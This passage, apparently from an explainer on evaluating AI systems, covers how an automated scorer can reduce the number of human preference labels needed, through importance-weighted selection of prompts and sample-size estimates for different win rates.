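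The evaluator can save more by sending people more of the prompts on which the scorer is unreliable. The optimal rule selects each prompt for labelling with a probability proportional to the square root of the scorer's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1, and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. This helps only if the scorer's reliability varies a lot between prompts and the evaluator can predict where it is low, which is hard before any labels exist.

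The number of labels a scorer saves also depends on the gap between the systems. If people choose A 60% of the time, about 190 labels give an 80% chance of detecting its lead. A scorer with the example's correlation would save about 35 of them, which may be too few to justify the extra analysis. If people choose A 52% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 4,900 labels, and the scorer could save about 900.
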